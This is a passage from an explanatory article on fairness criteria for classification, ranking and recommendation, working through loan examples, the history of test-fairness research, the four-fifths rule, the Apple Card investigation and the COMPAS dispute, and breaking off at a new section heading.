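# Fairness criteria for classification, ranking and recommendation, and why they do not carry over unchanged to generative AI

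## Decisions, scores and ranked lists: what a fairness criterion compares

In machine learning, a fairness criterion is a formal condition on the outputs of a system that makes or informs decisions about people. Most criteria compare groups, such as women with men or older applicants with younger ones, and require some number to be the same for each. Lenders, employers and online markets use statistical models to decide who gets credit, who gets an interview and whose goods customers see. A model can be accurate on average while serving some groups badly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

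Nearly all of these criteria assume structured input, either a table in which each case is a row of named fields, such as age, income and past defaults, or a table of interactions between users and items. They also assume an output that someone can count or rank. Generative systems produce open-ended text or images and often fit neither assumption, so the criteria do not carry over to them unchanged.

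Researchers developed fairness criteria for classification, ranking and recommendation. A classifier gives each case one label from a small fixed set, usually a pair such as "approve" and "refuse" or "interview" and "reject". *FairRF* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in software, describes classification of tabular data as the main task in its field.

A ranking system puts a set of candidates in order. The order may come from a formula that a person wrote, such as a weighted sum of grades and test marks, or from a model that learns from past examples how to score the candidates. The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) treats the second approach separately, as "learning to rank". People look more at the top of a list than at the bottom, so a low-ranked candidate can lose out without anyone rejecting them. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that ranking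 systems have responsibilities to the products, jobs and job applicants they rank as well as to the people searching.

Recommendation starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The cells record purchases, clicks or ratings, and most are empty. The system estimates how much each user would like the items they have not tried, and shows each user a short personal list. These lists affect both users and the providers of the items, so *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) separates fairness to users from fairness to items and their providers.

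Most of these outputs are based on a score, a model's numerical estimate for a case, usually of the probability of some outcome. A ranking system sorts by the score. A classifier compares it with a threshold and approves everyone above. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter in the online textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If p is the probability of repayment, that lender breaks even when p = 6(1 − p), so the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. Two lenders with the same model can therefore make different decisions, and one lender's decisions may satisfy a fairness criterion that the other's do not.

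Finally, a fairness criterion needs a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that defines the groups to compare. The choice matters because an audit by sex cannot reveal a gap by age, and categories that are too broad can hide gaps within them.

### The loan example

Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome the model predicts, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%. The lender approves some applicants and refuses the rest. Sorting each group's applicants by decision and true outcome gives a table of four cells, called a confusion matrix. Here "positive" means "will repay".

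| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Repayers refused (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulters approved (false positives) | 8 | 14 |
| Defaulters refused (true negatives) | 32 | 56 |
| **All applicants** | 100 | 100 |

Every rate that the group criteria use is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another sum.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
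|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 48/56 = 85.7% | 24/38 = 63.2% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

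The true positive rate and precision have the same numerator, and it is easy to confuse them. The true positive rate answers a question that a creditworthy applicant might ask: what were my chances of approval? Precision answers the lender's question about the loans already on its books: how many of these people will pay us back? In this example the first answer is the same for both groups and the second differs by more than 22 percentage points. The reason is simple arithmetic. The lender wrongly approves one defaulter in five in either group, but group B has 70 defaulters to group A's 40, and only half as many repayers to set against them. (The impossibility theorems generalise this.)

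The word "positive" causes much confusion. A bank that builds a model to predict default will probably call default the positive outcome, so a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Precision then becomes the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 72.7% (32/44) in group A and 90.3% (56/62) in group B. Group A had the higher precision when repayment was the positive outcome and now has the lower, although no decision has changed.

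Real lenders also know less than the table shows. They never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the 12 and the 6 are not in their records. "Repaid" also needs a definition. *Classification* analyses credit data from the US Federal Reserve, which recorded whether a person had fallen 90 days or more behind on an account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account, within a set period. By this measure, someone who paid 95 days late counts as a failure. Any flaw in the measure of the true outcome also affects a fairness criterion that uses it.

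With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, eight counts are enough to determine whether the lender meets any of the usual group criteria. An auditor chooses a statistic, computes it for each group and checks whether the results match. Criteria on scores use a similar check across the whole range of scores, not just the two sides of a threshold. These checks are appealing because they require no access to the model's workings or the lender's motives. But a prejudiced loan officer and an even-handed one facing groups with very different incomes could produce the same eight counts. Criteria that compare similar individuals, or compare a person with a hypothetical version of themselves in another group, need information beyond these counts.

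Sample size is another problem, because auditors usually see only a sample of people. Ferrara reports that standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes treating an audit as a statistical test and stating the smallest gap it could detect in a group of a given size.

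### Where the criteria came from

Most of the group criteria are about fifty years old. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by federally funded bodies and larger employers, and the tests that colleges and firms used to select people immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces what followed. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased against a group if predictions from a line fitted to everyone were consistently too low for that group's members. Cleary checked the SAT, a college admission test, against college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

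Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed, with different pass marks for different groups if necessary. In the loan example, the lender approves 56 people in group A, which has 60 repayers, and 38 in group B, which has 30. The ratios of approvals to repayers are 0.93 and 1.27, so the lender does not meet Thorndike's rule. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common name for this ratio in machine learning.

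The same year, Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into one notation, as rules about how strongly a test score may correlate with group membership. Suppose group membership correlates 0.2 with actual performance, the figure Darlington used, and the test score correlates 0.5 with performance. A version of Cleary's rule then requires a correlation between group and score of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Thorndike's requires 0.2. A rule under which group may affect the score only through performance requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the strictest rule requires zero. With a weaker test, the correlation required by Cleary's rule rises and the one required by the performance rule falls, so the gap between them widens.

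Nancy Cole argued in *Bias in Selection* that applicants who would succeed if admitted should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which means that true positive rates should be equal. Cole also calculated the share of each group that different rules would admit. In one case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, about 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority would succeed, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups. Taking the applicants with the best predicted performance admits 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority. Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% and 21.6%, and Cole's admits 16.4% and 20.9%.

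Compared with a rule that minimised the employer's risk, this lowered the expected success rate among those selected, from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75% in the two cases where the drop was largest. Cole thought this loss to the institution acceptable, particularly for public bodies, and thought it right that an institution with a poor test should bear the consequences itself. That position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about whose interests come first, which cannot be derived from statistics.

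Two more of today's criteria appeared soon after. Robert Linn described equal precision in 1973, without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, but dismissed the combination partly because they believed it could hold only if base rates were equal. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this belief was mistaken. In the loan example, both pairs of rates match even though the base rates are 60% and 30%.

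Then the work mostly stopped. Several of the participants had concluded that choosing between definitions meant choosing between values, and that more definitions would not settle that choice. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity criteria with an explicit weighing of social benefits. In 2001, Cole called the results of this research "ultimately disappointing". Test designers kept a narrower tool, differential item functioning, which flags a question if people of equal ability in different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Meanwhile, practice diverged from the research. From 1981 the US Employment Service reported job applicants' test results as percentiles within their own ethnic group, a policy known as race-norming, until Congress banned it in 1991.

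Computer scientists came to the problem separately. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) lists a 2008 paper by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini as one of the first on data mining that takes account of discrimination. Interest grew quickly after 2016, when journalists and a software firm disputed whether COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In the same year, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a criterion identical to Cole's and gave it nearly the same name, "equality of opportunity". Researchers are still connecting the two literatures. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) praises a new comparison by Cheng for covering the whole testing process and not only the final selection, which is the part that machine learning researchers mostly borrowed or reinvented.

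### Before, during or after training

A developer can enforce a chosen criterion at any of three stages. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts 341 publications on the subject by these stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. One such method, reweighing, gives some examples more weight than others. In the loan data, it would count each repayer in group B 1.5 times and each repayer in group A 0.75 times, so that both groups enter training with the equivalent of 45 repayers. In-processing builds the criterion into the training procedure, which can give the most useful model but requires control of that procedure. Post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs, for example by giving each group its own threshold. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind a widely known software toolkit, explains that post-processing is the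 only option for someone who can alter neither the data nor the training. The common objection to it is that it openly holds different groups to different standards, as race-norming did with employment tests.

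## Leaving out the sensitive attribute, and equal selection rates

The simplest proposal is to keep the sensitive attribute away from the model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness: the model may use any field except the ones that record sex, race or whatever else is at issue. The intuition is that a lender who does not know an applicant's sex cannot hold it against her. US lenders have little choice in any case, since federal law bars them from considering sex or race in credit decisions. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) points out that unawareness differs in this respect from the other definitions it compares, which can all make use of the attribute. (Free text has no such field to delete, which is one reason why the idea fails for language models.)

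Even when the sensitive attribute is left out, other fields often reveal it. Suppose that 90 of 100 loan applicants in group A live north of a river, and 80 of 100 in group B live south of it. Guessing each applicant's group from their address would give the right answer for 170 of the 200. A lender that approves everyone north of the river and no one south of it will approve 90% of group A and 20% of group B without seeing a group label. The address is a proxy, a field that stands in for the missing one. Redlining worked in much the same way.

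Deleting the address may not help much, because weak proxies can predict group accurately when combined. If five fields each predict a person's group correctly 70% of the time, independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. With fifteen such fields it is right 95% of the time. Real fields overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a lender may have hundreds of them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), call such proxies "redundant encodings". A lender could delete every field that correlates with group, but those would probably include income and payment history, leaving little to predict with.

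Leaving out the sensitive attribute also causes errors when the same feature means different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures, one that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into economics. An employer who knows only the second culture recruits economists from both, and so misses the most talented students from the first.

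Something similar can happen in lending. Suppose groups A and B each have 20 applicants with almost no credit record, of whom 10 in group A and 16 in group B would repay. A model without access to the group field gives all 40 the same estimated chance of repayment, 26/40 or 65%. If the lender's threshold is 70%, the lender refuses everyone, including the applicants in group B, who have an 80% repayment rate. With a model that used the group field, the lender would have approved group B.

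### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property jointly. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

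*Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), by the New York State Department of Financial Services, describes a regression analysis of applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. The bank had a programme to ensure that its model did not consider prohibited characteristics. Spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The Department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions.

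The model was therefore unaware in the required sense, and the regulator cleared it. But the couples' complaint had merit, because a mortgage in the husband's name alone builds his credit history but not his wife's, however they split the payments. The Department wrote that income, assets and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, so a lender can comply with the law and still perpetuate inequality. It also noted that payday lenders typically do not report repaid loans, while unpaid ones frequently end up on credit reports. Someone who relies on such loans and always repays them can therefore look like someone who has never borrowed, which is one way an empty credit record can mean different things in different groups.

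The investigation compared women with men who had the same credit characteristics. This comparison does not show whether women as a whole got fewer cards or lower limits, and the published report gives no figures that would show it.

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity addresses that separate question. It requires the same selection rate in every group. If Ŷ = 1 means approval and A is the applicant's group, the condition is

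P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The general condition, independence, also covers scores and requires the whole distribution of outputs to be the same in each group. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists several other names for the criterion, including "statistical parity", "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking". The formula does not use the true outcome, so an auditor can check parity without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Parity is also easy to enforce, since a single pass mark on race-normed percentiles selects the same share of every group.

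In the loan example, the selection rates differ by 18 percentage points and their ratio is 38/56, or 0.68. Under perfect parity, the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1. Without perfect parity, one system can be worse by the difference and another by the ratio. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point and have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 98% and 80% differ by 18 points and have a ratio of 0.82. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.83, which is fairly close to 1, but the second group's refusal rate is two and a half times the first's.

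Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection only among people who are alike in some stated legitimate factors, L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = b), for every value l.

Suppose the lender's legitimate factor is income, and its approvals break down as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, approved ÷ applicants | 52/80 = 65% | 26/40 = 65% |
| Lower income, approved ÷ applicants | 4/20 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
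| **All applicants** | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |

Conditional parity holds exactly, and the whole 18-point gap comes from the difference in incomes. Whether that excuses the gap depends on whether income is a legitimate factor, a judgement the formula does not include. If the auditor conditions on neighbourhood, a lender that redlines will pass, because it refuses everyone in the neighbourhood whatever their group. Conditioning on the true outcome gives equalized odds, which the lender in the income example also satisfies. The Apple Card regression was a conditional comparison of this kind, so how reassuring its result is depends on whether the credit characteristics it held constant were legitimate factors.

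### The four-fifths rule

Developers of popular fairness toolkits have built in a rule that the ratio of selection rates should be at least 0.8, and they often call this ratio "disparate impact". Both the number and the name come from US discrimination law. Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, if nothing legitimate justifies them. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and for housing in 2015.

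The four-fifths threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender in the example were an employer, its ratio of 0.68 would fall below the threshold, and it would need to select seven more people from group B to pass.

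The guidelines qualify the rule. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, but the gap is more than eleven times its standard error, too large for chance to plausibly explain.

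Neither passing nor failing the four-fifths rule settles whether an employer has discriminated. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it by validating it, usually with evidence that it predicts or measures job performance, and is supposed to look for an equally valid alternative with less impact. An employer that passes may still have rejected particular people because of their race. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists mistook one part of the law for the whole and so turned a rule of thumb about evidence into a moral requirement. The rule was also written for employment, so applying it to loans or search results needs its own justification.

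The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn much of its support for the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that told all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), stating that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims. On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC then planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. None of this repeals Title VII, the employment part of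 the Civil Rights Act. Private claims and claims under state law also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Should selection rates be equal?

One argument for parity is that recorded outcomes reflect past injustice. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity where a flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome untrustworthy. The Apple Card report contains an example. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation showed that the bank had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering prime loans to white borrowers with similar qualifications. Similar borrowers default more often on subprime loans than on prime ones, so some of the recorded defaults were probably due to the type of loan. A model trained on those records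 would give lower scores to people like the ones the bank had steered.

This is a strong argument for distrusting the 30% base rate in group B, but it does not show that selection rates should be equal. That would follow only if the true base rates were equal. Past injustice can also leave people less able to repay, for example because their families never built up savings. In that case the records are accurate, and a lender that approves more of these applicants will get more defaults, which damage the borrowers' credit as well as the lender's profits.

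Another argument is that the good being allocated should be shared. This argument works best for decisions that require no prediction, such as who sees a public notice about a training scheme. It works less well for loans, because people benefit little from a loan they cannot repay.

Suppose the records are right and the lender has a perfect predictor. The lender approves the 60 repayers in group A, the 30 in group B and nobody else. It makes no mistakes, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.68 achieved by the lender that wrongly approves 22 people and wrongly refuses 18. To reach parity, it must refuse some people it knows will repay or approve some it knows will default.

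The cost of equal selection rates to a lender depends on how much it loses when a borrower defaults. The lender from *Classification* loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If each repaid loan earns 1, the lender makes 90 with the perfect predictor. If it approves 45 people in each group, it earns 75 on repaid loans and loses 90 on defaults, for a net loss of 15. Its most profitable way to equalize selection rates is to approve 30 people in each group, for a profit of 60. It would then refuse 30 creditworthy people in group A without making any extra loans in group B, so a regulator who wanted to help group B would have achieved nothing.

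Parity can also hold while a lender serves one group carelessly. Suppose the lender keeps choosing as before in group A but picks 56 applicants from group B at random. Both selection rates are 56%, but only about 17 of those approved in group B would repay, against 48 in group A. Dwork and colleagues warn that someone could do this deliberately, to build up a bad record for a group and justify refusing it later. They also describe an advertisement shown to equal shares of both groups, but to interested members of one and uninterested members of the other. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) similarly objects that a firm can achieve parity by applying different, arbitrary rules to women and men.

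These objections rule out parity as a general definition of fairness, but an auditor can still treat unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate, roughly as the 1978 guidelines did. In the loan example, an auditor who saw the ratio of 0.68 would check whether the repayment records are sound and whether another model would predict as well with a smaller gap. If the records are sound and there is no such model, the lender could keep the ratio at 0.68. This check would not catch the lender that chooses at random in group B, so the auditor also needs to find out whether the approved borrowers in each group repaid their loans.

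The 2025 executive order objects even to this use, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes "all but requires" firms to balance their numbers by race, because that is the safest way to avoid being sued. The guidelines did allow an employer to defend a gap with evidence of validity. But a validity study may well cost more than evening up the numbers, so firms can end up treating a check with penalties attached as a target. The objection is much weaker when a firm calculates the ratio for its own use and then looks into the cause of any gap.

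## Equal error rates

Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing groups only among people with the same true outcome. If Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The two sides are true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. The general condition, separation, also covers scores. It requires people with the same true outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that drops the condition for y = 0, so only the true positive rates have to match.

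The lender in the loan example satisfies both, since it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. The perfect predictor also satisfies both, although it failed demographic parity, because it approves every repayer and no defaulters in either group. The lender that picked group B's applicants at random satisfied demographic parity but fails here, because it approves 56% of group B's repayers and 56% of its defaulters.

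Equal opportunity, unlike equalized odds, depends on which outcome counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues have in mind the advantageous one, such as repaying a loan. If a bank instead treats default as the positive outcome, equal true positive rates mean that it catches the same share of future defaulters in each group, but it may still reject creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in another.

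### Choosing the thresholds

A developer can impose either criterion on a finished model by post-processing. Suppose a public loan fund sorts applicants into three bands by score, and past cases show how many people in each band repay.

| Band | Group A: repayers, defaulters | Group B: repayers, defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42, 4 | 15, 7 |
| Middle | 12, 12 | 9, 21 |
| Low | 6, 24 | 6, 42 |

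The fund first calculates both rates for every possible cut-off. In group A, approving only the High band gives a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 70%. Approving the Middle band as well raises these to 40% and 90%. In group B, the rates are 10% and 50% for the High band alone, and 40% and 80% with the Middle band added. Plotting these points for each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, produces an ROC curve. Both curves run from 0% on each axis, where the fund approves nobody, to 100%, where it approves everybody. Group B's curve is lower in between because the bands separate its repayers from its defaulters less well.

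For equal opportunity, the fund needs a point at the same height on each curve. It can approve 80% of group B's repayers by accepting the top two bands. No cut-off gives exactly 80% in group A, so the fund accepts the whole High band and tosses a coin for each person in the Middle band. On average, this approves 48 of the group's 60 repayers and 10 of its 40 defaulters. With a finer score, the fund could set a threshold partway through the Middle band instead of tossing a coin.

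Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point, and these curves meet only at their ends. Randomising between two cut-offs lets the fund reach points below a curve, so it can bring group A down to group B's 40% and 80%. It approves everyone in group A's High band and a random third of the rest of the group, which on average means approving 48 repayers and 16 defaulters. If the fund considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful approval, this is the best point both groups can reach.

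The fund now makes six more bad loans in group A than it did under equal opportunity, and no more good loans in either group. It also has to ignore the difference between the Middle and Low bands in group A, although it knows that half the people in the Middle band would repay and only a fifth in the Low band would. No shared point can lie above the lowest curve, so the group that the score predicts worst limits the accuracy for everyone.

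Hardt and colleagues estimated what this would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white people who would not. A US lender could not lawfully correct this disparity by setting thresholds that depend on the applicant's race. In other settings the method is easy to apply, because error-parity, an open-source package by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt described in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), finds such thresholds automatically.

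### The COMPAS dispute

Unequal error rates became a public controversy in May 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Broward County, Florida, used the tool mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the county's 2013 and 2014 scores through a public records request, kept only those of the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool's developer labels 1–4 low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

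It had two full years of records for 7,214 people. The counts for Black and white defendants are below, where "flagged" means rated medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
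| **False negative rate** | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| **Precision** | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

The positive outcome here is a new arrest, so a false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS flagged but who was not arrested again. This happened to Black defendants nearly twice as often as to white defendants. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have had a low score.

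Northpointe (later renamed equivant), the company behind COMPAS, published a 37-page critique, and its web summary, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. Northpointe mainly argued that the score predicted equally well for both races, as the similar precision figures suggest. It said that an unbiased scoring rule produces unequal error rates when groups have different score distributions. It also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that, according to the company's own guide, supervision agencies pay more attention to both medium and high scores. Counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with a false positive rate three times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

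ProPublica and Northpointe divided by different totals. ProPublica calculated the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged, which matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, which matters to a judge reading the score. Both calculations are right, but when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalize both rates across them.

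These two error rates are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its reply, where it wrote that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those are the percentages of defendants *without a new arrest* whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk. Among the defendants it flagged, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the gap is reversed.

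ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This result is harder to explain by a difference in base rates. But the regression left out the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also used, so it does not show that two people with the same answers got different scores.

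*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error in the data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only among people who did.

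### One threshold, unequal error rates

Northpointe's defence is an instance of a more general objection, which Corbett-Davies and Goel set out in detail in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They begin with how a judge should decide whom to detain. If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the harm of detaining someone, the judge does best to detain anyone whose risk of committing one is at least 25%. This threshold should be the same for every defendant, provided that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone.

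Groups usually differ in how risk is distributed among their members, and must differ if their base rates do. Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 20% or 60%, a tool reports these risks without error, and judges detain everyone above 50%. In group C, 50 of 100 defendants have a 60% risk, compared with 20 of 100 in group D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
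| Detained, would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Released, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| **False positive rate** | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| **False negative rate** | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |

The pattern resembles the one in Broward County, even though the tool is accurate and the judges apply the same standard to everybody. Whether judges apply the same standard depends on how they treat defendants at the margin, just above or below the threshold, but error rates also depend on people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

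If all this is right, a gap in error rates is not evidence that groups were treated unequally, and closing it requires holding them to different standards. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, showed that under several fairness criteria, the rule that best protects public safety needs a different risk threshold for each race. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Starting from a 25% threshold, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures by mistake, as its own discussion makes clear.) Judges would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30%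 risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this hurts both groups, because white defendants face too strict a standard and Black communities suffer most of the extra crime.

The arithmetic is correct, but the premises can be disputed. Mistakes may harm some people more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and that a similar argument could justify different thresholds by race. The 2017 paper also warns that pursuing public safety alone can produce stark racial disparities.

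Another premise, which *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) identifies as almost universal in this literature, is that the decision rule does not change anyone's behaviour. If it does, error rates may matter after all. The threat of prison deters people less if the courts are likely to imprison them even when they commit no crime, and the false positive rate measures how likely that is.

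### Do unequal error rates prompt better data?

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly by the incentives it creates. Without it, a lender with poor information about a small group can refuse most of its members and lose little profit. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for that group reduce the lender's profit more, so the lender has a reason to collect better data. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors, so better prediction and fairness should eventually go together. Critics of equalized odds prefer a different standard, which applies a single threshold on true risk to everyone. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) offers some support for the link between accuracy and fairness even by that standard, since it proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from it.

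Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in false positive rates often has nothing to do with poor information. They measured how well their Broward risk estimates ranked people by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This probability was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately worsened the estimates for Black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average estimate. The false positive rates became equal only when the probability for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

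A group's false positive rate can also fall because the group is treated worse. Suppose Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents for trivial offences, and COMPAS had correctly given them all low scores. The 805 false positives ProPublica counted would then be out of 2,795 people instead of 1,795, and the rate would fall from 45% to 29% without benefiting anyone.

So equal false positive rates are a poor target, but a gap between groups can still be a useful warning. In the 2003 credit data, unlike the Broward data, the scores were less predictive for minority groups, so better information could have narrowed the gap. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should compare how well the score ranks people within each group before deciding what is wrong.

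This is close to what Hardt and colleagues recommend, since they treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. They construct two hypothetical cases to prove that the statistics alone cannot show whether a score is fair. In the first, the best score uses a trait that merely reveals a person's group, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, it uses only income, which directly determines the chance of repayment. Group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those three must produce the same result for both, even though the first looks like profiling and the second looks like ordinary lending.

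### Biased and missing outcomes

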